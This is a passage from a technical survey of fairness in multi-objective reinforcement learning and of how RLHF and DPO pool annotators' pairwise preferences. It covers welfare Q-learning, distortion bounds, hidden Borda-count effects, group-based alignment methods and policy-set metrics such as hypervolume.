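Fan and colleagues adapted Q-learning, a standard method that stores its estimates in a table. Their version, *welfare Q-learning*, stores a vector *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each state *s* and action *a*, with one estimate of future reward for each user. It works as follows:

1. At the start of a run, set every user's running total to zero.
2. In each state, add each action's estimated future rewards to the running totals, and take the action with the highest welfare for the sum. Occasionally, take a random action instead, to explore.
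3. Observe the reward vector **r** and the next state *s*′.
4. In *s*′, find the action *a*\* whose future rewards alone have the highest welfare.
5. Move the old estimate a small step, of size α, towards the new evidence:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\big[\mathbf{r}+\gamma\,Q(s',a^*)-Q(s,a)\big]$$

6. Add **r** to the running totals, discounted for the time elapsed, and return to step 2 until the run ends.

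Suppose the running totals are 6 for A and 0 for B. Going east would add 3 to each total, and going west would add 1 to A's and 5 to B's. With the product as the welfare function and no discounting, east gives 9 × 3 = 27 and west gives 7 × 5 = 35, so the policy goes west.

Step 4, however, ignores the running totals and would choose east here, since 3 × 3 is more than 1 × 5. The table therefore records what would happen if the policy ignored those totals from the next state onwards, so it is only a rough guide to what a policy with memory can achieve. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not guaranteed to find the best policy.

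The proof that the table converges assumes that each update brings any two tables closer together, which is not always true. If two actions have estimated values of (10, 1) and (1, 10), a tiny change in one estimate can switch which action is chosen and change each component of the recorded vector by about 9 points.

No efficient method can be expected to get arbitrarily close to the best ESR policy for the geometric mean. Fan and colleagues prove this by turning a known hard problem, dividing indivisible items among people, into a learning problem where each step presents one item and the action decides who gets it. An efficient method does exist for maximising the geometric mean of average returns.

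In a simulated taxi service, welfare Q-learning had the highest geometric mean of the methods tested and the second-highest total. It beat a memoryless policy that used the same table. No weighted sum led the taxi to serve every route. A simple rota that switched routes every 227 steps came close to welfare Q-learning. In a second test, where the agent collected gold, gems and swords, a rota did clearly worse because it passed over nearby useful items. Learning slowed as the number of users grew.

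Kim, Suh and colleagues avoid the mismatch between steps 2 and 4 by including the running totals in the state and changing the reward. Each step's reward is the increase in welfare it causes:

$$\tilde r_t = W(\mathbf{R}_{\text{so far}}+\mathbf{r}_t)-W(\mathbf{R}_{\text{so far}})$$

These increases add up to the welfare of the whole run, so ordinary learning methods work again. For example, if the totals are 2 and 3, one more point for the first group raises the product by 3, and one more for the second raises it by 2. But the training data must cover many combinations of state and past rewards.

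The same researchers trained a taxi with two passenger groups under each criterion and observed 100 runs. The ESR policy consistently served both groups within a run, while the SER policy served only one group in each run and balanced them across runs. In a navigation task with three goals, the SER policy had higher average returns but a much larger spread, so fairness in every run came with lower average performance.

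### Do memory and randomness make policies fairer?

Siddique and colleagues prove three results about policies that maximise a generalised Gini function of average returns, which is an SER criterion.

The first result concerns the *convex coverage set*, which contains every policy that is best for at least one weighted sum of the objectives. They prove that this set always contains a policy with the highest Gini welfare, so an algorithm can search it without missing the fairest option. But the result holds only if mixtures count as policies. If the only choices are always favouring A, always favouring B, and the steady policy, their Gini values with weights 0.8 and 0.2 are 2, 2 and 4. The steady policy is the fairest, but no weighted sum selects it because one of the other two always scores at least 5. An equal mixture of those two gives each group an average of 5, so its Gini value is also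 5. This mixture is the coin flip described earlier, which leaves one group with nothing in every run.

The other two results are that the best policy with memory is at least as fair as the best one without, and that the best randomised policy is at least as fair as the best deterministic one. Under SER, a memoryless policy that randomises can in principle match the average returns of any policy with memory, so memory is most useful when randomising is unacceptable or when each run has to be fair. Predictability is a good reason to avoid both memory and randomisation. d'Almeida and Mossé (2026), in *Design Principles for Tabular Multi-Policy MORL in Infinite Horizons*, note that some problems call for a policy that always takes the same action in the same state. A farmer deciding what to plant might want such a policy.

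Siddique and colleagues tested three algorithms. F-MDQ replaces the weighted sum in an existing method, Envelope, with the Gini function. FN-MDQ adds memory, and FNS-MDQ adds memory and randomness. The three test tasks were protecting sea otters and the abalone they eat, collecting three resources on a grid, and choosing advertisements for seven products.

The new algorithms had higher Gini scores than Envelope and two other baselines in all three tests, and FNS-MDQ also beat the other two new algorithms. The baselines' lower scores are unsurprising, since they never trained on the Gini function. Comparing the new algorithms with each other is more informative about memory and randomness. The table gives hypervolume, the volume of outcomes that a policy set beats, with the reported margins.

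| Algorithm | Species (10⁴) | Resources (10⁵) | Advertising (10⁹) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope | 2.35 ± 0.18 | 17.51 ± 3.73 | 10.55 ± 1.96 |
| F-MDQ | 2.22 ± 0.19 | 16.92 ± 1.63 | 10.45 ± 2.40 |
| FN-MDQ | 2.34 ± 0.07 | 20.38 ± 1.49 | 10.51 ± 2.42 |
| FNS-MDQ | 2.91 ± 0.20 | 24.40 ± 2.22 | 10.62 ± 2.45 |

Memory and randomness both clearly helped in the resource test. In the species test, most of the gain came from randomness, and in the advertising test the differences were far smaller than the margins. But hypervolume measures the range of good trade-offs available, so these numbers don't measure how fairly any one policy treats the groups.

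### Missing the right policy in a random environment

Learning can also fail under SER when the environment is random. In *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* (2025), Ding, Vamplew and colleagues studied a task in which a spaceship delivers goods to a planet and returns. On each leg it can take a slow route that always succeeds, a faster one that succeeds 90% of the time, or a teleporter that succeeds 85% of the time. The user wants the shortest average time that still lets at least 88% of trips succeed.

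The best of the nine possible policies takes the faster route out and the slow route back. It succeeds 90% of the time and takes 14.5 units of time on average. A standard value-based method found it in only 1 of 20 training runs. Another 13 runs ended with the slow route out and the faster one back, which succeeds equally often but takes 19.9 units. When the researchers gradually reduced the learning rate to limit noise, all 20 runs ended with this slower policy.

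This happens because the method chooses the return route using only what can happen from the planet onwards. From there, the faster route has a 90% chance of success, which seems good enough. But if ships also take the faster route out, only 81% of all trips succeed. The right choice at the planet therefore depends on how many ships fail to reach it. The same problem can arise with a promise that a farming district will get enough water in 88% of years.

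Ding and colleagues tried three remedies, all with a falling learning rate. Adding a penalty for failure led to the best policy in all 20 runs, but in none after they added a stop to the route. Keeping statistics on all trips also worked in all 20 runs, but failed in all 20 when they swapped the times for the two legs. Committing to a complete policy before each trip worked in at least 19 of 20 runs on every version, but the number of complete policies grows exponentially with the number of states. With three actions, two states allow 9 policies and twenty allow about 3.5 billion.

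Methods that adjust the whole policy directly are more promising. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that one such method needs about as much data as ordinary reinforcement learning, in the sense that halving the permitted error takes roughly four times as many samples. The proof covers smooth concave welfare functions of average returns, but not a hard threshold like the spaceship's 88%.

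### When harm builds up over days, months and years

SER and ESR each apply the utility function at one timescale, but people can suffer harm at several. Mertens and colleagues illustrate this with three workers who share three toxic tasks. A very high dose can injure a worker within a day, and smaller doses can do so over a month or years. A worker's daily dose is the task's toxicity multiplied by one minus the worker's skill, plus random variation. On the most toxic task, the most skilled worker gets about 17.5 units a day and the least skilled about 56. The limits are roughly 25 units a day and 400 a month.

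The researchers trained schedules under four criteria:

- ESR, applied to each month, rotated the workers and kept everyone's monthly dose near 400, but sometimes exceeded the daily limit.
- SER, applied to average monthly doses, protected the two more skilled workers and sacrificed the least skilled.
- A criterion applied to each day separately mostly kept workers on tasks that suited their skills.
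- The product of all three criteria gave the least skilled worker the most toxic task even more often than SER did.

Combining timescales therefore didn't protect everyone. A likely reason is that the utility curve is steep near the limit and almost flat far beyond it, so giving the worst task to a worker already well over the limit barely lowers the score. A welfare function that gives extra weight to the worst-off would counteract this. The experiment used only three training runs per criterion and a different algorithm for each criterion, so some of the differences may come from the algorithms. Mertens and colleagues present the experiment as an illustration.

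### Reporting the spread as well as the mean

An evaluator who reports only each group's mean can't distinguish the coin flip from taking turns. Listing each group's result in every run would show the difference. If there are too many runs to list, the evaluator can report each group's mean, its score in the worst tenth of runs, and the share of runs in which it falls below an agreed minimum.

Groups can endure long periods of hardship even when their totals within a run are equal. Suppose a run lasts ten years and only one of two groups, A and B, can have water each year. Alternating gives each group five years of water and never leaves either without it for two years in a row. Serving A for the first five years and B for the last five gives the same totals, but each group goes five years without water. Flipping a coin every year also gives each group five years of water on average, but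 any particular group has a 51% chance of going without for at least three years in a row. The results should therefore also include the longest period each group goes without water.

Detecting rare disasters requires many test runs. If a policy ruins one group in 1% of runs, an evaluator who watches 50 runs has a 61% chance of seeing no such case, and one who watches 300 has a 5% chance. Repeating the training five times and reporting the variation between the averages cannot replace these runs, because it measures how reliably the algorithm learns. The people around the lake will live with one trained policy, and they need to know how much their results could vary under it.

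## Learning from pooled preference data

An evaluator comparing the four dam policies could look up how each group scored them. Developers who tune language models with RLHF usually have many thousands of choices between pairs of answers instead of group scores, and the way they pool these choices takes the place of a welfare function. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, describe the loss function, which training minimises, as an implicit rule for aggregating preferences.

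### From many people's choices to one reward

RLHF works in four steps:

1. Annotators see a prompt and two candidate answers, and choose the one they prefer.
2. The developer assumes that the chance of choosing answer *x* over answer *y* depends only on the difference between their rewards. This is the *Bradley–Terry model*:

$$P(x\succ y)=\sigma\big(r(x)-r(y)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

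3. A computer finds the single reward function *r* that makes the recorded choices most likely.
4. The developer trains the policy to give answers with a high reward, minus a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here π_ref is the original model, *D*_KL measures how much the new policy's answer probabilities differ from the original model's, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, merges the last two steps by training the policy on the choices without a separate reward model.

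When two answers have equal rewards, the model predicts a 50% chance that a person will prefer either one. A reward difference of 1 raises the higher-reward answer's chance to 73%, and a difference of 2 raises it to 88%. This is a sensible description of one slightly inconsistent person, but Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that people who each follow the model need not follow it as a group.

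Sometimes no reward fits the pooled choices. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example in which annotators prefer the first of three answers to the second two thirds of the time, and prefer the second to the third and the third to the first just as often. Each answer's reward would have to exceed the next one's by ln 2, so the first answer's reward would have to exceed itself by 3 ln 2. Dong and colleagues show that reward models that distinguish more finely between answers can run into more of these cycles. In their tests on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, a medium level of detail often gave the best fit.

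### Why strong preferences count for too little

Suppose 60% of people gain 2 units of utility from answer X compared with answer Y, and the other 40% lose 6.

| Group | Share of people | Gain from X over Y | Chance of choosing X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 60% | +2 | 88.1% |
| Minority | 40% | −6 | 0.2% |
| Everyone | 100% | −1.2 on average | 52.9% |

People choose X over Y in 53% of the comparisons, so the fitted reward for X is about 0.12 higher than for Y, and training moves the policy towards X. Yet people are better off with Y by 1.2 units on average. More data of the same kind would not fix this, because 53% is already an accurate measure of how often people choose X.

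The error arises because the Bradley–Terry curve is steep in the middle and almost flat at the ends. A preference of 2 units produces the preferred choice 88% of the time, so making it three times as strong can add only 12 percentage points. If the minority lost 600 units instead of 6, X would still win 52.8% of the comparisons.

The data contain information about the strength of preferences only because people choose inconsistently. If everybody always chose the answer they liked better, X would win 60% of the comparisons no matter how much the minority stood to lose. The model therefore measures each person's utility by how consistently they choose. A hurried annotator who clicks almost at random appears nearly indifferent, while a careful annotator with mild preferences appears to have strong ones.

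### A hidden Borda count

The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model predicts as many wins for each answer as that answer had in the data. If every answer faces the same mix of opponents, a higher reward means a higher predicted share of wins, so ranking answers by reward is the same as ranking them by share of comparisons won. That share is a form of the Borda count, which gives an option a point for every option ranked below it. Shirali and colleagues show that DPO produces the same ranking when each answer's probability is measured relative to its probability under the original model.

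The opponents therefore matter. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, two equally common types of user value three answers as follows:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Answer 2 has the highest average. It also wins the pooled ranking when answer 3 makes up 2% of the candidates and the other two are equally common, but answer 1 wins when answer 3 makes up 4%. Answer 1 beats answer 3 slightly more often than answer 2 does, and answers 1 and 2 are so close that a few more comparisons with answer 3 change the result. The winner changes although everyone's preferences stay the same, and this would happen even with unlimited data.

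To see how common this is, Shirali and colleagues estimated the rewards of different political groups from 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could alter the pooled ranking for 306 questions, and the top option for 136 of them. In half of the affected cases, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability from some options to others was enough.

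Pooling can also favour answers that nobody likes much. Suppose a third of users value a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third swap the values for long and short, and the last third value medium at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each average 1.33, while medium ones average 1. But medium narrowly beats each of the others in the pooled comparisons, because two thirds of users mildly prefer it in each comparison and the results barely reflect how strongly the remaining third prefer the alternative.

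### What anonymous comparisons can't reveal

The 53% for X could also come from a population in which everybody gains 0.12 from X, so that X really is better on average. A method that uses only anonymous choices can't distinguish the two populations, so it must give the wrong ranking for one of them. Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that, with at least two answers and two types of user, no method can reliably learn the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons.

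Knowing which choices came from the same person helps a great deal. If each annotator independently judges X against Y twice, they pick X both times in 47% of cases in the divided population but only 28% in the uniform one. Shirali and colleagues use such pairs to estimate how much people disagree, and then correct DPO for it. The correction is approximate, but it needs only a link between two choices, not the annotator's name or background. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices are not enough to recover the hidden types in full, and that annotators have to rank three or more answers.

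Exact learning is possible if one annotator of every type labels each comparison, but the method discards every comparison on which the types disagree. Suppose there are two types, one gaining 2 from X and the other losing 6. They agree only 12% of the time, and they choose Y in 98% of those cases. When they agree, the odds of Y are the product of the two types' odds, so the strength of both preferences counts in full. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any direct method of this kind that learns the right policy must discard every comparison with a disagreement.

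Publishing only averaged labels removes this information before anyone can use it. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on annotator disagreement, gives the example of HelpSteer2, a dataset that at first included only the mean of five annotators' scores and later added the individual scores. It also cites evidence that training on aggregated labels rewards a model as much for a decisive answer when annotators disagree as when they agree.

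### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage by *distortion*, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility a method delivers, taken for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 2 means that people might get, on average, only half the utility they could have had. The theorems assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, the number of comparisons is unlimited, and each person chooses *x* over *y* with probability σ(β(*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*))), where β is the same for everyone and describes how reliably people choose the answer they prefer.

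The bounds are built from one expression:

$$D(\beta)=\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

| β | Chance of choosing the better answer when utilities are 1 and 0 | *D*(β) | *D*(β)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

When each person contributes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below *D*(β). *Nash learning from human feedback*, an alternative to RLHF, achieves exactly this bound. It looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in more than half of the pooled comparisons, without fitting a reward. RLHF and DPO do worse. When the policy may move any distance from the original model, their distortion is at most *D*(β)², and for large β it is at least about β, twice that of Nash learning.

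The lower bound comes from populations in which every comparison is a tie. For example, suppose β = 5 and a fifth of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while the rest value the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.1. Every pair of answers then splits the votes almost 50–50, so no method can identify the special answer, but its average utility is 0.2, compared with 0.08 for any other.

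RLHF can do far worse when the policy has to stay close to the original model. Suppose the original model gives answers *a* and *b* about equally often and almost never gives *c*, but nearly every comparison in the data is between *c* and one of the other two. Let β = 10. One person in 5,000 values *b* at 1 and the other two answers at 0, while everyone else values *c* at 1, *a* at 0.1 and *b* at 0. Both *a* and *b* lose to *c* almost every time, but *b* gets a higher reward because the few people who prefer it make it lose slightly less often. The policy can't move much towards *c*, so it mostly gives *b*, although the average utility of *a* is 500 times as high. In the construction by Gölz and colleagues, the loss grows exponentially with β. If the choice of one answer in a pair can depend on the other, the loss is unbounded even at a fixed β.

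This example requires a large mismatch between the answers people compared and the answers the model gives. Developers often take the answers for comparison from the model they are tuning, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do in that case. Their result is a good reason to avoid such mismatches, but it is weaker evidence that losses this large occur in existing models.

Nash learning doesn't solve this problem either. Like RLHF, it would choose X over Y in the earlier example because X wins more than half of the choices. Its guarantee applies to the average over the whole population, so it can leave any particular group badly off.

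These bounds are still much better than those for error-free rankings, which don't show how strong preferences are. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) proves that, with rankings alone, the distortion of any voting rule, even a randomized one, can grow with the square root of the number of features that describe the options.

### Whoever labels more counts for more

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* makes the weights in pooled training visible. It assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features, such as length or formality. The effect of a trained model can then be summarised by a single list of numbers, its *impact* ψ, which records how far the model shifts its choices towards each feature compared with picking between two answers at random. The welfare of person *n* is

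$$U_n=\theta_n\cdot\psi$$

where θ_n lists the weights that the person gives to the features. Because welfare is linear in ψ and the achievable impacts form a convex set, finding the model with the highest total welfare becomes a standard linear optimisation. Minimum levels of welfare for individuals or groups are simply linear constraints. The solution is the same as if the people at their minimum had extra weight in the total.

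Under these assumptions, and if the training questions have the same mix as the questions in use, the paper proves that a model trained by RLHF on pooled choices gives everyone the same expected welfare as a much simpler procedure, which picks a random annotator for each question and answers as that person would. An annotator's chance of being picked is proportional to how many questions of that kind they labelled, so people who supply no labels have no influence. If a few people strongly prefer one answer and nearly everyone else slightly prefers the opposite, picking annotators at random can deliver an arbitrarily small share of the best total welfare. The paper found no such extreme case in its four datasets of real preferences.

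*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many preference judgements come from a very small pool of annotators, sometimes inside the developer's own organisation. HH, a widely used open dataset, has 169,352 comparisons from 115 people, an average of almost 1,500 each.

### The case for pooling

Pooling is a good way to learn the many preferences that nearly everyone shares, such as wanting correct answers to factual questions. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) had a language model play people of different ages and backgrounds and rate six explanations of why the sky is blue, two of them wrong. Choosing among the six at random had a distortion of 1.74 for the worst-served group. Nash learning on the pooled comparisons reduced this to 1.36, in part because it learned to avoid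 the wrong explanations.

Pooling also averages out individual mistakes. Separate rewards lose some of this advantage because each is learned only from one group's data. In the method of Brodkey and colleagues, the error bound for a group depends on the number of its members in the sample. If a group makes up 4% of users, the whole sample must therefore be about 25 times as large to give that group the same guarantee as the whole population. For small groups, a pooled reward that is slightly wrong for them may be better than a noisy separate one.

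The pooled reward can also be close to the average even when people disagree. Shirali and colleagues simulated three types of user, who preferred short, medium-length or long text, and mixed their choices without labelling the user types. A standard reward model trained on the mixture agreed with the true average in 89.6% of test cases. Training only on choices where all three types agreed raised this to 93.9%. DPO achieved 67.4% and 71.7%, so switching from DPO to a reward model made a much larger difference than training only on unanimous choices.

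Finally, RLHF follows the majority's preferences under some conditions. Dong and colleagues cite a proof that it does so when a single evaluator labels each comparison. One annotator per prompt is common in practice. They also cite a proof that a suitable reweighting of the Bradley–Terry loss can enforce majority preferences. Anyone who thinks a shared model should follow the majority can therefore defend pooling. But the majority also chose X, so the 40% who lose 6 units from it won't accept this defence.

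### What the remedies do to X and Y

The remedies for pooling give quite different results in the example. In the table, the majority gets a utility of 2 from X, the minority gets 6 from Y, and each group gets zero from the answer it likes less. The percentages are how often the policy gives X.

| Method | X | Majority | Minority | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled RLHF or Nash learning | 100% | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.20 |
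| Worst-group training | 75% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.50 |
| Population-proportional | 60% | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.68 |
| No group worse off than with a coin toss | 50% | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.80 |
| Separate rewards, then averaged | 0% | 0.0 | 6.0 | 2.40 |
| Personalised answers | depends on user | 2.0 | 6.0 | 3.60 |

*Worst-group training* became known through MaxMin-RLHF (2024), which sorts the comparisons into groups with similar preferences, fits a reward for each group, and trains one policy to raise the lowest group's reward. The method has to find the groups, and it also requires a zero point on each group's scale, which comparisons don't determine. If the minority's utilities were 10 for X and 16 for Y instead of 0 and 6, its members would make the same choices, but the majority would always be the worse-off group, so the method would always give X. Shirali and colleagues prove that only a weighted sum can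 give the same ranking for every set of rewards that fits the comparisons. This rules out both the minimum and the product.

*Population-proportional alignment* aims to give each answer in proportion to the share of people who like it best. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) motivate it with an example in which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other. RLHF and Nash learning would both always give the majority's answer, and a shift of two percentage points would reverse the result. A proportional policy would give the answers 51% and 49% of the time.

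With more than two answers, pairwise choices don't show how many people have each answer as their favourite. But everyone whose favourite is *x* prefers it to every other answer, so their share can't exceed *x*'s lowest win rate against any rival. Kim, Zhang and colleagues' method gives each answer a probability proportional to this upper limit. Suppose 50% of people rank three answers X, Y, Z, 30% rank them Y, Z, X, and 20% rank them Z, Y, X. The lowest win rates are 50% for X, 50% for Y and 20% for Z, so the policy chooses X and Y about 42% of the time each and Z about 17%. Y is chosen more often than the 30% share of people who favour it, while X and Z are chosen less often than their shares of 50% and 20%.

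The drawback is that the policy often gives answers that lose most comparisons. In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, RLHF's choice beat a random film in 77.8% of comparisons, and the proportional policy's choices did so in 59.9%. However, the proportional policy gave every film a probability at least 49% as large as the share of people who liked it best, whereas RLHF gave some people's favourites no chance. Kim, Zhang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee proportionality and also always choose an answer that beats every other in a majority vote. The averages overstate the gain for individual users, because someone in the minority still gets the wrong answer most of the time. Proportionality is also a poor rule for deciding how often to provide dangerous instructions that, say, 1% of people want.

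*Separate rewards* avoid flattening strong preferences because the computer fits each group's curve separately before averaging. As a practical solution, Shirali and colleagues recommend fitting a reward for each type, averaging the rewards, relabeling the comparisons with the average, and then training as usual. This requires knowing each annotator's type, and training and storing a model for each type. It also gives Y every time, so 60% of people always get the answer they like less. That is the right result for a utilitarian who trusts the scale, but the majority could reasonably ask why it should lose every time because others answered more consistently.

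*Personalised answers* do best for both groups because neither has to give anything up. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that an average reward describes a user who may not exist, and that personalisation serves people with unusual tastes better without harming anyone else. Besides using clusters or numerical profiles, developers can store a small set of extra model weights for each user, or put the user's past requests and stated wishes into the prompt. Gârbacea accepts that personalisation can narrow what people read, entrench their present values and make manipulation easier, and proposes to personalise only within safety limits that apply to everyone. The claim that nobody is harmed holds for the length of an explanation, but fails when one user's answer affects other people, as with advice on how to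 get round a safety rule. Personalisation also can't help when a single decision has to serve everyone.

Brodkey and colleagues propose a compromise between one policy for everyone and a separate policy for each user. Their method keeps a mix of answers for each of several named groups, such as older users or parents. A user who belongs to more than one group gets a weighted blend of those groups' mixes, and the user's comparison updates each of those mixes. Brodkey and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the distortion for every group is at most *D*(β), the best possible guarantee for a population as a whole. If a group's members share a favourite answer that the policy is allowed to give, the group's distortion approaches 1. But the developer has to name the groups in advance and know which ones each user belongs to, and unnamed groups get no guarantee of their own.

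### Results group by group

Brodkey and colleagues tested this on 3,369 people who had rated four coffees. They turned each person's ratings into one simulated comparison for training, and used the ratings of people left out of training to measure how well six overlapping groups fared. These were all respondents together and groups based on age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. The table gives the worst-served group's distortion, averaged over many runs.

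| Method | Worst-group distortion |
|---|---|
| Group-based learning | 1.08 |
| Coffees at random | 1.12 |
| Group-based algorithm with everyone in one group | 1.25 |
| Nash learning on pooled comparisons | 1.28 |

Both pooled methods gave respondents as a whole better coffee than random choice did, but they made several groups worse off. The first and third rows used the same algorithm, so comparing them shows that most of the gain came from using the groups. The ratings are from real people, but the comparisons are simulated, and the researchers chose the groups by judgement after seeing some of the data. There were also only four coffees to choose from, far fewer than the number of answers a chatbot can give.

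Community Alignment, from the technology company Meta, is the largest relevant dataset of real choices between chatbot answers. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, collected 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. About two thirds of the comparisons were in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can measure disagreement directly. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, up from 19 in PRISM, an earlier dataset designed for diversity. Having more comparisons per person makes it more practical to estimate a reward for each person.

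*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* did this for 2,387 of these annotators. Both pooled RLHF and maximising total welfare left some of them worse off than picking between answers at random would. Guaranteeing everyone a minimum level of welfare removed this harm but lowered average welfare, and the loss grew as the minimum rose. A few people with unusual preferences accounted for most of that loss. The results rely on only 15 features to describe the answers, so they could be wrong for people who care about something else. The size of the problem also varied by subject. Annotators disagreed about which chatbot answers were better, but in choices about kidney allocation and food distribution they mostly disagreed about how much a feature mattered.

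There is less evidence on how accurate reward models are for different groups. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) simulated three groups of 20 raters, which preferred concise, detailed and technical answers respectively. They compared one shared reward model with separate models for three clusters of raters.

| Group | Shared model's accuracy | Separate models' accuracy |
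|---|---|---|
| "Majority" | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| "Minority" 1 | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| "Minority" 2 | 40.3% | 73.1% |

Separate models reduced the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points, and every group gained. Gopinadh and colleagues attribute the original gap to a dominant majority, but their three groups were the same size, and the group they call the majority ended up the worst served. The shared model was right only 46.9% of the time overall, worse than chance, so it is a weak baseline. They also trained no policy, so the experiment can't show what responses a chatbot would have given any of these raters.

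*Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) tested an existing reward model on questions about social bias and found that its results differed significantly depending on which group a question was about. For nationality, the model gave the highest reward to the correct answer on 33% of questions about Asian people and 55% of those about Italians. This measures how the model judges questions about a group, which may be quite different from how well it predicts that group's preferences.

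Even an excellent method of combining preferences can't learn about answers that annotators never see. Zhang and colleagues surveyed nationally representative samples from the same five countries, 15,000 people in total, about everyday chatbot requests. The answers varied along two well-known dimensions of values: traditional or secular, and focused on security or on self-expression. Preferences varied widely within every country. But 21 leading models of the time, answering in English, nearly always leaned towards secular and self-expressive answers, which matched the preferences of only 41% of people. When a model wrote four candidate answers independently, in 60–80% of cases none of them was traditional, or none was focused on security. For example, a grieving person who wants a religious reply can't choose one if all four candidates are secular.

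The researchers then tried to train models towards each of the four values. Fine-tuning hardly worked with candidate answers that models had written independently, even when the answers came from 21 different models. When the researchers instead asked one model to write four answers that represented diverse values, the tuned models beat the originals in roughly 70–90% of comparisons. Another language model chose the preferred answers and judged the results in this experiment, so the percentages don't measure how satisfied people would be. The results still show that a developer can exclude a group's preferences before any annotator makes a choice.

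## Scoring a set of learned policies

Learning a set of policies postpones the choice of trade-off, but limits that choice to the policies in the set. If training never finds a policy that suits one of the groups, no later vote or negotiation can select one. Each summary metric that researchers use to compare policy sets is biased towards some kinds of policy.

### Hypervolume and its reference point

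Suppose an algorithm has learned three policies for two groups, with scores of (9, 1), (6, 4) and (5, 5). Hypervolume, the most common metric, is the size of the region that these policies beat, measured from a *reference point* that is worse than all of them:

$$\text{HV}(S)=\text{Volume}\Big(\bigcup_{\pi\in S}\big[\mathbf{z},\mathbf{V}(\pi)\big]\Big)$$

Here *S* is the policy set, **z** is the reference point, and the square brackets stand for the box with **z** and the policy's return vector at opposite corners. If **z** is (0, 0), the policy (9, 1) covers an area of 9, (6, 4) adds 18, and (5, 5) adds 5, so the set scores 32.

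A set that dominates another always has the larger hypervolume. But in most comparisons each set is better for some trade-offs, so the result depends on how the metric weights one group's gains against another's. Suppose the algorithm finds one more policy. An extreme policy that scores (20, 0.5) would add a strip 11 wide and 0.5 high, an area of 5.5, while a compromise that scores (5.5, 4.5) would add only 0.25. The extreme policy adds 22 times as much, even though two groups looking for a deal would probably find the compromise more useful.

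The reference point also matters, because a nearby one favours policies in the middle of the front and a distant one favours the extremes. If we lower its second coordinate to −5, the strip becomes 5.5 high and the extreme policy adds 60.5, while the compromise still adds 0.25. Researchers often put the reference point at or slightly beyond the *nadir*, which combines the worst score on each objective. The nadir of the original three policies is (5, 1). Measured from there, (9, 1) and (5, 5) cover no area, although each is one group's favourite, and the set's whole score of 3 comes from (6, 4). To avoid this, de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, moved the reference point a tenth of each objective's range beyond the nadir.

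For a single policy, hypervolume is the Nash product with the reference point as the benchmark. Hypervolume rankings, like Nash product rankings, stay the same if one group changes its unit of measurement, as long as the reference point is converted to the new unit.

It is also hard to tell from a gain in hypervolume how much anyone benefits. When Hayes and colleagues trained policies for a simulated dam, the expected utility metric almost doubled in one round of training, while hypervolume rose by only 30%.

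### Sparsity, the epsilon indicator and expected utility

*Sparsity* measures the gaps between neighbouring policies, and lower is better:

$$\text{Sparsity}(S)=\frac{1}{|S|-1}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{i=1}^{|S|-1}\big(v_j(i)-v_j(i+1)\big)^2$$

Here |*S*| is the number of policies, *m* is the number of objectives, and *v*ⱼ(*i*) is the *i*-th value after sorting the policies' scores on objective *j*. For the original three policies, the gaps are 3 and 1 on each objective, so the sparsity is (9 + 1 + 9 + 1)/2 = 10. A low value can mislead, because two nearly identical policies, such as (5, 5) and (5.1, 4.9), have a sparsity of 0.02. *LEMUR* (2026), a paper on learning several objectives from people's preferences, therefore recommends reading sparsity together with hypervolume. Many papers also report the number of policies in the set, which can mislead in a similar way because fifty policies can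 all make nearly the same trade-off.

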